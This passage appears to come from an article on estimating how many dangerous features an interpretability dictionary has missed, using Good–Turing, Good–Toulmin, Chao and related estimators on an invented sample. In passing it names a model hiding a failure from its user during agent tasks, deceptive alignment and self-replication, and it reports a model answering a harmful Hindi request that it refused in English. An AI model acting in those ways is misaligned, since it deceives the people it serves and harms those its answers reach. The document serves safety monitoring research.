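In Good and Turing's original setting, each observation belongs to one species, as when an ecologist nets a single butterfly. The proportions of all species therefore add up to 1, and the missing mass is a probability. A text may activate several features at once, like a trap that holds several species.

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) works out the theory for this case. It uses the Bernoulli product model, in which each text contains feature *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, independently of the other features and of the other texts. The probabilities need not add up to 1. Their sum, *W*, is the average number of features per text and only has to be finite.

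The difference between an expected count and a probability is easiest to see in genetics, where one genome carries many variants. Ayed and colleagues applied the estimator to DNA data from ten regions of the genome. From 20 Yoruba individuals, they estimated that one more person would show about 88 variants absent from the first 20. With 40 individuals, the estimate fell to about 27. Both numbers make sense as expected counts, but they are too large to be probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

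The new estimator turns out to have the same formula, *K*₁/*n*, and Ayed and colleagues show how it relates to the classical one. In the invented catch, *W* for dangerous features is about 286/100,000, or 0.00286 per text. Multiplying this by the classical estimate gives

(286/100,000) × (20/286) = 20/100,000

The number of meetings cancels. When *W* is this small, the two models are nearly the same, because few texts contain even one dangerous feature. The version for features still has the advantages of giving a rate per text, which is the unit needed for monitoring, and of remaining valid if some texts contain several dangerous features.

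### How far off the estimate could be

Ayed and colleagues prove that the average squared error of *K*₁/*n* is at most about 2*W*/*n*, whatever the individual frequencies, and that no other estimator can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. The error grows with *W* because a text with many features involves many unrelated estimation problems, and their errors add up.

This guarantee is weak for the invented catch, because the square root of 2*W*/*n* is about 24 firings per 100,000 texts, more than the estimate of 20. However, the worst case is far from what the reviewers observed. With observed counts in place of expected ones, an intermediate step in the proof bounds the variance by roughly (*K*₁ + 2*K*₂)/*n*², where *K*₂ is the number of doubletons. This gives a standard error of √30, or about 5.5 firings per 100,000 texts, and an approximate 95% interval from 9 to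 31. At those rates, the unseen features would fire between 90,000 and 310,000 times over a billion texts.

Ayed and colleagues also derive an interval that holds for any sample size and any frequencies, without approximation. For the invented catch, the interval runs from 0 to 73 per 100,000 texts. A team that wanted a guaranteed upper limit would have to use 73 per 100,000, or about one firing per 1,400 texts.

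In their simulations the estimates were much more precise than that, mainly because there were many singletons. In one, 100,000 features had frequencies of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 1,000 observations, the missing mass was 4.04 on average and the estimate was 4.03, with a 95% interval from 3.70 to 4.48. In another, rare features contributed much less and there were only 50 observations. The true value was 0.34 and the interval ran from 0 to 1.39. The invented catch, with its 20 singletons, is closer to the second case.

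The classical estimate of 7% is about equally uncertain. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calculates that its mean squared error is at most about 0.608 divided by the number of observations. With 286 meetings, the typical error could be as large as 4.6 percentage points. That worst case arises when all the features are equally common, but here one feature appeared in 90 texts. Putting the observed counts into Skorski's general formula gives a standard error of about 1.9 points.

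Reading more texts reduces the error, but the missing mass shrinks too, so the error can remain large relative to it. In *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) prove that for any estimator, there are some frequencies for which the relative error keeps exceeding, say, 15% with a probability that does not fall to zero however many texts one reads. They also prove that *K*₁/*n* does become accurate in relative terms if the frequencies are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few features fire often and very many fire rarely. Heavy tails help because they ensure a steady supply of singletons.

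### Fixing the rule before reading

The reviewers count only dangerous features, which are a small part of everything they read. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the class of features is fixed in advance, counting only the singletons in that class still gives an estimate whose average squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*.

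The estimate can be badly wrong if the sample influences the choice of class. In one construction, the class is often exactly the set of items that appeared once in the sample. No unseen item belongs to it, so its true missing mass is zero, but the estimate is about 37%. Reviewers could introduce a similar error without noticing if they find an odd feature in a single text and widen their definition of "dangerous" to include it. Each such decision adds a singleton and raises the estimate by one firing per 100,000 texts, even if no unseen feature fits the wider definition.

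The reviewers can choose among definitions written beforehand with little loss of accuracy, because Feldman and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of definitions.

### Newer estimators

Since so much depends on the singletons, several researchers have tried to get more out of the other counts. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that Good–Turing is the first term of a longer expression. In the classical setting with *n* meetings, let *f*ₖ be the expected number of features met exactly *k* times. The expected missing mass is then

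*f*₁/*n* − *f*₂/C(*n*, 2) + *f*₃/C(*n*, 3) − …

plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Using all the terms removes nearly all the bias, but the bias was tiny to begin with. For the invented catch, the second term is 5/40,755 and changes the estimate from 6.99% to 6.98%. Chance variation in the counts is a much larger source of error, and the longer formula does nothing to reduce it.

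Lee and Böhme therefore search for a formula whose estimates vary less. The same expectation can be written in many equivalent ways, and each suggests a different estimator. Their program starts from one expression, changes it at random and keeps the versions with the lowest estimated squared error for the given sample. To estimate that error, the program roughly approximates the true frequencies, partly from the Good–Turing estimate it is meant to improve on.

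They tested the program on six kinds of artificial distribution. According to the 2025 version, the program's estimators beat Good–Turing in over 93% of runs when there were at least as many observations as classes, and their squared error was roughly 80% of Good–Turing's. That makes the typical error about 11% smaller. If the gain carried over to the invented catch, the standard error would fall from 5.5 to about 4.9 firings per 100,000 texts.

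The new estimators' advantage over Good–Turing might not carry over to feature dictionaries. Their weakest result in the 2024 preprint came from a heavy-tailed distribution with 200 classes and only 100 observations. They still beat Good–Turing in 74% of the runs, but their average squared error was 3% higher. A dictionary with millions of rare features probably resembles this case more than the favorable ones.

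Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, treat a sample dominated by singletons as fragile and move the Good–Turing estimate closer to 50% the more fragile the sample is. In their worked example, a language model answers the same question 15 times, giving six distinct meanings, three of which occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20% and the corrected estimate is 20.4%, while the true value is 21%. Across their artificial distributions, the corrected estimator performed about as well as plain Good–Turing on missing mass. With their settings, the 7% in the invented catch would become between 7.2% and 7.5%, a change well within the margin of error.

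So the original estimator is hard to improve on by much, and a team would probably gain more from reading additional texts than from using a more sophisticated formula.

### How many features, and how grave?

The missing mass is a rate, so it does not determine the number of unseen features. A rate of one firing per 5,000 texts could come from 20 features that each fire on one text in 100,000, or from 200,000 that each fire on one in a billion. By the rule of three, the sample limits the frequency of any one unseen feature to about one text in 33,000. It sets no lower limit, so estimating the number of unseen features requires other methods, which also use the doubletons.

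The rate also doesn't measure severity. A feature for white lies adds as much to it per firing as a feature for culturing a pathogen. Reviewers can partly correct for this by choosing a narrower class beforehand, such as biological weapons, and counting only the singletons in that class. If two of the 20 singletons belonged to it, the estimated rate for the class would be two firings per 100,000 texts.

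A narrower class has fewer singletons to count. If none of the 20 singletons concerned biological weapons, the estimated rate for that class would be zero, but the true rate could still be positive. The rule of three would put its 95% upper bound at about three firings per 100,000 texts, or about 30,000 firings of unseen biological-weapons features in a billion texts.

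## How many dangerous features would more searching find, and how many are there in all?

The missing mass describes only the next text. A team deciding whether to read another 100,000 texts needs a forecast of how many new dangerous features they would reveal, while a team that hopes to make a claim about every feature needs the total. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the forecast as what one will discover and the total as what one could discover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators knew the total number of people who had died but still had to forecast how many of them the recovered remains would identify. For dangerous features, both numbers are unknown. The forecast is easier to estimate because features too rare to turn up in the planned search do not affect it.

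For the hypothetical catch of 40, the total is the number of dangerous features that would eventually rank among the five most active on some text of the same kind.

### From butterflies to the next 100,000 texts

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher gave an answer, and in 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin improved on it with a formula that needs only Corbet's table. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, it gives

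118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked the same question about Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain about 885,000 words, of which about 31,500 are distinct. Efron and Thisted concluded that he probably knew more than twice as many words as he used.

The alternating signs come from a short derivation. Suppose a feature fires on an average of λ texts in a search the size of the first one. By the Poisson distribution, it is absent from the first search with probability e^(−λ). If the second search is *t* times as long, the feature turns up there with probability 1 − e^(−*t*λ). The expected number of new features is therefore the sum, over all dangerous features, of

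e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−*t*λ)) = e^(−λ) · (*t*λ − *t*²λ²/2 + *t*³λ³/6 − …)

The right-hand side uses the standard series for the exponential function. In the same Poisson model, e^(−λ)λ is the probability that the feature appears in exactly one text of the first search, e^(−λ)λ²/2 the probability that it appears in exactly two, and so on. Summed over all features, these probabilities are the expected numbers of singletons, doubletons and the rest, for which one can substitute the observed counts:

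new features ≈ *t* · *K*₁ − *t*² · *K*₂ + *t*³ · *K*₃ − *t*⁴ · *K*₄ + …

This is the Good–Toulmin estimator. It assumes nothing about how the λ's are distributed. Orlitsky and colleagues note that in the Poisson model it is the only estimator that is right on average for every possible set of frequencies.

For a second 100,000 texts, *t* is 1, so the reviewers add the features that appeared in an odd number of texts and subtract the others:

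20 − 5 + 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 16

They should expect about 16 new dangerous features, compared with 40 in the first 100,000 texts. The first term, 20, is the missing mass multiplied by 100,000. It is a count of firings, so the later terms correct for features that fire on more than one of the new texts. Such repeats hardly matter in a short search. For 10,000 further texts, the forecast is 1.95 new features, almost the same as the 2 given by the missing mass alone.

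Eriksson estimates the variance of such a forecast as the forecast plus the sum of *t*^(2*i*) over the features found, where *i* is the number of texts in which a feature appeared. This assumes that no text contains more than one dangerous feature and that the catch is large. With *t* = 1, the variance is 16 + 40 = 56, so the standard error is about 7.5 and the 95% interval is 16 ± 15, or roughly 1 to 31 new features.

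The forecast's error can be larger when features fire together. Since the reviewers read five features per text, a text can supply at most five dangerous ones. Eriksson proves a bound on the squared error that does not require the features to fire independently. With the observed counts, the bound is (5 × 2 − 1) × 40 + 16 = 376, which means a typical error of at most about 19. That is more than the forecast itself, although only very strong clustering would bring the error near this limit. Computing a proper interval when many features fire together is still an open problem.

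A better formula would not help much at this range. Eriksson shows that when the further search is no longer than the first, the worst-case squared error of Good–Toulmin is at most 1 + *t* times the lowest that any estimator could achieve, and so at most twice. Good–Toulmin also meets two conditions: its forecast depends only on the counts and on *t*, and its forecasts for two unrelated groups of species add up to its forecast for the two combined. Any other estimator that meets both conditions has a worst-case error that grows as fast as if one always forecast zero.

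### Why 300,000 more texts are too many

Suppose the team reads 300,000 more texts, so that *t* = 3. The weight on each count is now a power of three. One feature in the catch appeared in 90 texts, so it contributes −3⁹⁰, or about −9 × 10⁴². This is far larger in size than all the other terms combined, so the forecast is a negative number with 43 digits. If the feature had appeared in one more text, the forecast would have been positive and about three times as large.

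If one tries to fix this by stopping the sum early, on the grounds that a feature seen 90 times is no evidence about features never seen, the forecast depends on where one stops. It is 60 after one term, 15 after two, and then 96, −66, 177, −552 and 1,635 as each further term is added. Orlitsky and colleagues show that no fixed stopping point is safe, because for any such point there are distributions in which most species appear about that many times, and the last term then dominates the sum.

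The errors at successive stopping points tend to have opposite signs, though, so averaging over many stopping points cancels much of them. This is called smoothing. If *L* is a randomly chosen last term, the average is

new features ≈ Σ −(−*t*)^*i* · P(*L* ≥ *i*) · *K*ᵢ

The probability P(*L* ≥ *i*) falls quickly as *i* grows, which limits the effect of the high powers of *t*. Efron and Thisted had already derived one such estimator differently in their work on Shakespeare. In their version, *L* is the number of heads in *k* tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is 1/(1 + *t*). Researchers used it for decades without a proof that it worked or a rule for choosing *k*. Orlitsky and colleagues provided both, and found that a probability of heads of 2/(2 + *t*) works better.

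With *n* = 100,000 and *t* = 3, their rule for the better coin gives *k* = 6, and the forecast for the invented catch is

57.2 − 34.5 + 36.9 − 29.0 + 10.0 − 3.0 ≈ 38

Features that appeared in more than six texts now have no weight. Efron and Thisted's coin, with *k* = 10, also gives 38, but this agreement is only limited support for the forecast because both sums weight the same few counts similarly. Eriksson's variance formula, applied to the better coin's weights, gives a standard error of about 38, as large as the forecast. A feature that appeared in four texts has a weight of −14.5, so one more such feature would lower the forecast by more than a third.

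The choice of *n* matters here too. Most of the 100,000 texts contained no dangerous feature and so added nothing to the counts. If *n* is instead the 286 meetings with dangerous features, the rule gives *k* = 4. The forecast changes only slightly, to 39, but its standard error falls to about 19. Earlier cutoffs make the forecast more stable but also more biased, and the standard error does not include that bias.

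### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Orlitsky and colleagues measure error as a fraction of the largest possible number of discoveries, which is one new species per future observation. On this scale, they prove that the mean squared error of the smoothed estimators is at most a constant times *n*^(−1/*t*), whatever the frequencies. For a fixed *t*, this bound shrinks as *n* grows. But if *t* equals the natural logarithm of *n*, then *n*^(−1/*t*) is e^(−1), or about 0.37, for every *n*, so the bound doesn't shrink with more data. They also prove that, for any method, some frequencies lead to an error of at least a constant times *n*^(−*c*/*t*), for some fixed *c*. So without further assumptions, no method can reliably forecast a search much longer than log *n* times the first one.

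The logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, which suggests a horizon of a little over a million further texts. It is fairer to count only the 286 meetings, which gives a logarithm of 5.7 and a horizon of fewer than 600,000 texts. Both horizons are rough, because the proofs fix the horizon only up to a constant. The guarantee is also weak with so few meetings. An error of even a tenth of the 858 further meetings (three times 286) would be 86 features, more than twice the forecast.

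Eriksson improves on smoothing in the range between *t* = 1 and the horizon. Eriksson uses a computer program to search directly for the weights on *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on that minimize an upper bound on the worst-case error, instead of choosing a distribution for *L*. The worst-case squared error is at most six times that of the best possible weights. Eriksson had substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in proving how fast the error falls.

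In simulations, the new estimator's confidence intervals were far more reliable than those of the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator. Eriksson drew about 1,000 observations from each of eight distributions, forecast a search five times as long, and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. The new estimator's intervals did so in about 95% of runs for seven of the distributions, and in 78% for the eighth, in which 5,000 species were equally common. The smoothed estimator's intervals had coverage between 0 and 90%. For words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, coverage was 95.5% with the new estimator and 14.7% with the smoothed one. The new estimator also did well on real collections, which included butterfly records, genome fragments and the text of *Hamlet*, but no method was best on all of them. The smoothed estimator is better when almost nothing remains to be found.

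So a team planning to read 300,000 more texts should probably use Eriksson's weights and still expect a wide interval. Estimating beyond the horizon requires an assumption about the rarest features, usually that their frequencies follow a power law. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022) argue in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* that such assumptions are often worth making, because estimators built for the worst case can perform poorly on ordinary data.

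### A lower bound on the total

A forecast for an endless search would be an estimate of the total, but the horizon rules that out. It is still possible to prove that the total is at least a certain size. The statistician Anne Chao did this in the 1980s with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that for any two lists of numbers *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ,

(Σ *a*ⱼ²) · (Σ *b*ⱼ²) ≥ (Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ)²

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, give the argument for data like the invented catch. Let feature *j* fire on a share *p*ⱼ of texts, and choose *a*ⱼ = (1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*/2) and *b*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*/2 − 1). The inequality becomes

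Σ(1 − *p*ⱼ)^*n* · Σ*p*ⱼ²(1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*−2) ≥ [Σ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*−1)]²

Each sum has a familiar meaning. The first is the expected number of features that appear in no text, *K*₀. The second is the expected number of doubletons divided by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and the one in square brackets is the expected number of singletons divided by *n*. Rearranging, and putting the observed counts in place of expected ones, gives

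*K*₀ ≥ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *K*₁²/(2*K*₂)

For the catch this is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 unseen features, or at least 80 in all.

The Good–Turing estimates give the same number. The unseen features together fire on about 20 texts in 100,000, and the singletons each fire on about one text in 200,000 on average. Unseen features should on average be no more common than singletons, so it would take at least 40 of them to produce 20 firings per 100,000 texts.

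Chao and Colwell explain that the bound is nearly exact if the unseen features and the singletons have about the same average frequency. It matters little how much the common features differ in frequency, because they hardly affect *K*₀, *K*₁ or *K*₂.

If some unseen features are much rarer than the singletons, the bound can be far too low. Suppose the dictionary also had 10,000 dangerous features that each fire on one text in 10 billion. Together they would add an expected 0.1 singletons to the catch, so the reviewers would very probably see the same table and calculate the same 80, but the true total would be over 10,000. The catch alone therefore can't give an upper bound.

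The calculated bound also has a sampling error, and Chao's variance formula gives a standard error of about 26 features. Because the estimate is skewed, Chao and Colwell compute the confidence interval on a logarithmic scale, which here gives 52 to 168. The interval accounts for chance variation in the 20 singletons and five doubletons, but not for features much rarer than the singletons. The estimate is sensitive to the small number of doubletons. If one of them had turned up in only one text, there would be 21 singletons and four doubletons, and the estimate would be 95 instead of 80.

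Chao and Colwell also describe how to calculate how much more reading it would take to find all 80 features, if 80 were the true total. Reading continues until the expected number of singletons falls below one half. For the catch, this takes about 1.26 million more texts. Finding 72 of the 80 would take only about 320,000, so most of the reading would go toward finding the last eight.

#### Chao1 and Chao2

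The bound has two versions, which the ecologists Robert Colwell and Jonathan Coddington named Chao1 and Chao2 in 1994. Chao1 uses the number of individuals of each species, such as butterflies caught in a net. Chao2 uses the number of sampling units, such as traps, that contain each species. The formulas are nearly identical, but *n* in the small correction (*n* − 1)/*n* is the total number of individuals in Chao1 and the total number of sampling units in Chao2.

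Counting texts and counting tokens can give very different results for features. The catch records the number of texts in which each feature appeared, so Chao2 applies. Chao1 would apply if we instead counted every token on which a feature fires. A feature for nerve agents might fire on 30 tokens of the only text that mentions them. It is a singleton for Chao2, but for Chao1 it would be a fairly common feature with 30 individuals. Counting tokens would remove most singletons from the table, and singletons are the evidence that features are missing. Ecologists often count units because the individuals in a flock or school can be hard to count, as Chao and Colwell note.

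### Other totals from the same catch

Ecologists have many other estimators of the total. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compares about twenty, including most of those that follow.

The jackknife estimates how many features are still missing from the drop in the number found when one text is left out. Leaving out a random text loses 20/100,000 of a feature on average, because only singletons can disappear. If the number of features still missing after *n* texts is proportional to 1/*n*, that number is (*n* − 1) × 20/100,000, or about 20. The first-order jackknife estimate of the total is therefore 40 + *K*₁ = 60. The second-order version adds a term proportional to 1/*n*² to the number missing, and gives 40 + 2*K*₁ − *K*₂ = 75.

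Both assumptions about the shortfall are convenient rather than well founded, and they also cap the estimate. Singletons cannot outnumber the features found, so the first jackknife can at most double the number found and the second can at most triple it, however many features there really are.

Another approach starts from coverage, the share of future meetings that will be with known features. For the catch, coverage is 1 − 20/286, or 93%. If all features were equally common, the reviewers would have found 93% of them, and the total would be 40/0.93 = 43. This is clearly too low, because common features account for most of the meetings, so 93% overstates the share of rare features found.

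The abundance-based coverage estimator, or ACE, deals with this by setting the common features aside. The usual cutoff is ten. In the catch, six features appeared in more than ten texts, and the method simply counts them. The other 34 account for 74 meetings, so their coverage is 1 − 20/74, or 73%, and the first estimate of the number of rare features is 34/0.73 = 46.6. ACE then adds a correction for differences in frequency among the rare features themselves. It estimates their squared coefficient of variation, a measure of relative spread, as 0.86, and multiplies it by 20/0.73, which adds 23.7 features. The total is 6 + 46.6 + 23.7, or about 76. (Ecologists call the version for sampling units ICE. The difference is negligible here.)

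The result depends on the cutoff, as Schmitz and Rahmann warn. For the same catch, ACE gives 71 with a cutoff of 5 and 92 with a cutoff of 20.

Two other formulas use more of the table than Chao's bound does. Chao and Colwell describe an improved version of Chao2 that also uses the numbers of features that appeared in three texts and in four, which raises the bound to 86. A formula by Krisana Lanumteang and Dankmar Böhning assumes that frequencies follow a gamma distribution, a curve that either has a single peak or falls steadily. It estimates the number of unseen features as 3*K*₁³*K*₃/(4*K*₂³), which is 144, for a total of 184. This estimate is extremely unstable because it divides by the cube of the number of doubletons, and there are only five. Six doubletons would lower the total to 123.

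| Method | Answer for the invented catch | What it assumes about the features |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Toulmin, 100,000 more texts | 16 new, 56 found by then | Nothing about frequencies |
| Smoothed Good–Toulmin, 300,000 more texts | About 38 new, 78 found by then | Nothing about frequencies, but very uncertain for so small a catch |
| Coverage alone | 43 in all | All fire equally often |
| First jackknife | 60 in all | The number still missing falls as 1/*n* |
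| Second jackknife | 75 in all | As above, with an additional 1/*n*² part |
| ACE, cutoff of ten | 76 in all | The features seen up to ten times show how much rare ones vary |
| Chao2 | At least 80 in all | Nothing about frequencies; close to the truth if unseen features are about as rare as singletons |
| Improved Chao2 | At least 86 in all | Like Chao2, but with enough features in three and four texts |
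| Lanumteang and Böhning | 184 in all | Frequencies follow a gamma distribution |

All these methods also assume that the texts are independent draws from the same source and that the labels are right.

Several of the estimated totals are close to 80, but this is weak confirmation because they all rely on the same 20 singletons and a few other features. Some of the totals also fit poorly with the forecasts. The first jackknife estimate is 60 features in all, but the Good–Toulmin forecast is that reviewers will have found 56 after only one more search of the same length. The smoothed forecast after 300,000 more texts is 78, which is higher than the totals from the second jackknife and ACE. That forecast has a large standard error, so the comparison proves little, but it does suggest reading those totals as minimums.

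Schmitz and Rahmann's tests support that reading. They simulated nine populations, each with 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species, and drew samples of 1% to 90% of each population. Chao1 and ACE were among the most accurate estimators of the total number of species for many populations, but were usually too low when the sample was small or there were many rare species. For one mixture of two kinds of species, both were too high once the sample exceeded 40% of the population. Schmitz and Rahmann recommend forecasting how many new species further sampling would find, rather than estimating the total, whenever one can say how large the future sample will be.

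A monitoring team can usually say this, since it knows roughly how many texts its model will process. But a billion texts is 10,000 times the size of the invented search, which is far beyond the horizon.

### How many theorems does a language model know?

Researchers have already used these methods to estimate how much language models can recall, though not to count their features. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems each of nine models could name. They asked each model for 20 theorems 30,000 times, for up to 600,000 answers per model. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. Then they counted how often each theorem appeared and applied Efron and Thisted's smoothed estimator.

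Famous results such as the Pythagorean theorem appeared repeatedly, while many others appeared only a few times. ChatGPT-3.5's output included 868 different theorems, and ChatGPT-4o's included 702. But a larger share of ChatGPT-4o's theorems were rare, and the estimated total was higher for ChatGPT-4o (1,189) than for ChatGPT-3.5 (1,064). The largest estimate was 1,706, for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters whose output included 1,432 theorems. Gemini 1.5 Flash's output included 100, and its estimated total was 515.

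To test the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and forecast how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The forecasts were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the visible part, which is good evidence for forecasts over that range. The published totals, however, are forecasts for *t* = 100. That is far beyond the method's guaranteed range, which extends to roughly the logarithm of 600,000, or about 13, and no test covered it.

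Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing at around *t* = 80. The formula levels off for any data when the number of coin tosses, *k*, is fixed, and they fixed it at 6, 8 or 10 for each model, so the plateau doesn't show that the models were running out of theorems. As *t* grows, the weight on the singletons approaches *k*, the weight on the doubletons approaches −*k*(*k* − 1)/2, and the other weights also converge. With *k* = 2 the limit is 2*K*₁ − *K*₂, the second jackknife. The totals for *t* = 100 are in effect higher-order jackknife estimates and depend on the same assumptions.

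The estimated totals also depend on the prompt and the sampling method. Clearer instructions, a request for 20 theorems instead of 10, and more random sampling of the model's words all raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. A count of dangerous features similarly depends on which texts reviewers run. If they drew their 100,000 texts from cookery forums, a forecast of 16 new features would apply only to running more texts from cookery forums.

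## Do the assumptions of species counting hold for features?

The estimates from the hypothetical sample of 40 dangerous features assume that the texts are drawn independently from the source of interest, that a feature is a stable unit like a species, and that every label is correct. None of these assumptions quite holds for dictionary features. Some violations only make the estimates less certain, while others make them too high or too low.

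### Features that fire together

Features fire in groups, but the simplest species-counting theory treats each find as independent, as if every text contained a single feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which narrow features fire along with a broader parent feature but rarely with one another. Several features can also each cover part of one continuous concept, and then they fire together or in smooth succession. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes this from features firing together only because two separate concepts tend to appear in the same texts.

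The model Eriksson uses allows any such grouping. Each text supplies a set of features, and the sets are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but the features within a set may depend on one another in any way. The only restriction is a maximum set size, *B*, which is 5 for reviewers who read the five most active features on each text. Eriksson shows why some restriction is necessary with the example of animals that all live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none. Until someone finds the cave, nobody can tell from the data how many animals it holds.

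The worst-case squared error of the Good–Toulmin forecast grows with *B*². For example, if every species is replaced with five that always appear together, the forecast and the number of later discoveries both become five times as large. The error does too, so the squared error becomes 25 times as large. Eriksson proves that the worst-case squared error of every other estimator also grows this way, even if the estimator uses a record of which species appeared together.

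The invented catch is far from that worst case, which would require texts full of dangerous features. Of the 500,000 feature activations the reviewers read, only 286 were of dangerous features. Eriksson's tighter bound, which limited the typical error of the forecast to 19 features, grows only in proportion to *B*.

Joint firing does not bias the forecast, because the forecast is a sum over features, and correlation between the parts of a sum does not change its average. It only makes the forecast more variable, so the usual intervals are too narrow. How to calculate correct intervals is an open problem. Nobody has even proved that the number of species found is approximately normally distributed in a large sample when each set has two members.

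As a rough check, Eriksson suggests that reviewers count the pairs of features that first appeared in the same text. If there are few such pairs compared with the number of features found, the dependence is negligible. Three such pairs in the invented catch would raise the variance of the forecast from 56 to at most about 62, and the standard error from 7.5 to at most about 7.9.

Repeated texts are a more serious problem, because Eriksson's model still requires the texts themselves to be independent. Suppose five of the 20 singletons came from news reports that another website had copied. If the sample had also included the copies, those five features would have been doubletons. The Chao estimate of unseen features would have fallen from 40 to 15²/(2 × 10), or about 11, although the copies contained no new information.

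A team can delete exact copies, but passages from one long document or conversation also resemble each other. The team could treat each whole document as one independent unit, much as Eriksson treats days of butterfly collecting, rather than single butterflies, as independent. *B* would then be much larger. With 100 texts per document, a set could contain 500 features, and the bound on the forecast's typical error would rise from 19 to about 200, even if the numbers of features found and forecast stayed the same.

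### Texts on which a feature cannot fire

Suppose a deception feature is active only during long agent tasks, in which a model works with tools for hours and then hides a failure from the user. The feature never fires on web pages, so it will never be a singleton there, however many pages the reviewers read, and it adds nothing to any of the estimates. The estimates may be good for web pages, but no formula can correct them for features that have no chance of appearing in the sample.

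Anything with even a very small chance of being sampled, however, should turn up in a large enough sample. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample would probably contain neither, but a larger one would eventually include both.

The size of the error depends on how often the missing kind of text occurs in use. The estimate from the catch, which contained web pages, was 200,000 firings of unseen dangerous features per billion texts. Suppose that 1% of the texts in use are agent tasks, and that unseen dangerous features fire on average once per 100 tasks. The agent tasks would then add about 100,000 firings per billion texts. If half of the texts were agent tasks, they would add five million. The estimate for the remaining web pages would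 be only 100,000, which is too low for the total by a factor of about 50.

A feature that activates on a request in one language may not activate on the same request in another. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, processed the same request in English and in Hindi. The request was about selling a child for sex. One feature for sexual exploitation and human trafficking had an activation of 0.62 on the English prompt and zero on the Hindi one. The model refused the English request but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi one. Reviewers who had only Hindi texts might never have found this feature, although it was in the dictionary.

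A team can make rare dangers easier to find by adding texts about them. To explain their features, Weng and colleagues assembled 200,000 queries, a quarter of them with risky content. The firing frequencies then describe this mixture, so a missing mass calculated from them would probably be too high for ordinary use. Adding texts also works only for dangers that someone has thought of. The *Safe-SAIL* features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror, and Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' aims) and self-replication among the subjects still to be covered.

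### Features as species

Within one finished dictionary, features are in one respect better units for counting than species, because each has its own entry and the list never changes. Problems arise when we treat the entries as stand-ins for concepts or apply one dictionary's count to another.

Feature splitting is the best-known problem, since it can increase the number of dangerous features without adding concepts. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

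In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a list that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry had added information if the smaller dictionary then rebuilt the model's activations better, and overlapped with something already there if it did worse. How closely the entry's direction matched those in the smaller dictionary predicted the result fairly well. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure", and the other 879 resembled entries the smallest already had.

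Larger dictionaries find new concepts, but they also combine concepts that smaller dictionaries already represent. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three entries for colors and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalizes every active feature, so it favors the nine combinations over the six parts. Similarly, if five weapons each appear in ten settings, such as emails or news reports, one dictionary could have five dangerous features, one per weapon, and another could have 50, one for each weapon in each setting.

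To see whether real entries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary's 49,152 entries. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries on average. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and several other things. Across the dictionary, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The breakdowns were still meaningful enough that a language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the matching entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

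A feature for nerve agents might break down in the same way, into chemistry and weapons, and a smaller dictionary might have only those two. *MetaSAEs* (2026) tries to prevent such combinations by penalizing them during training, but the strength of the penalty can also change the count. Even at a fixed dictionary size, the features learned vary with the random initialization, especially the rarely firing ones, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also found.

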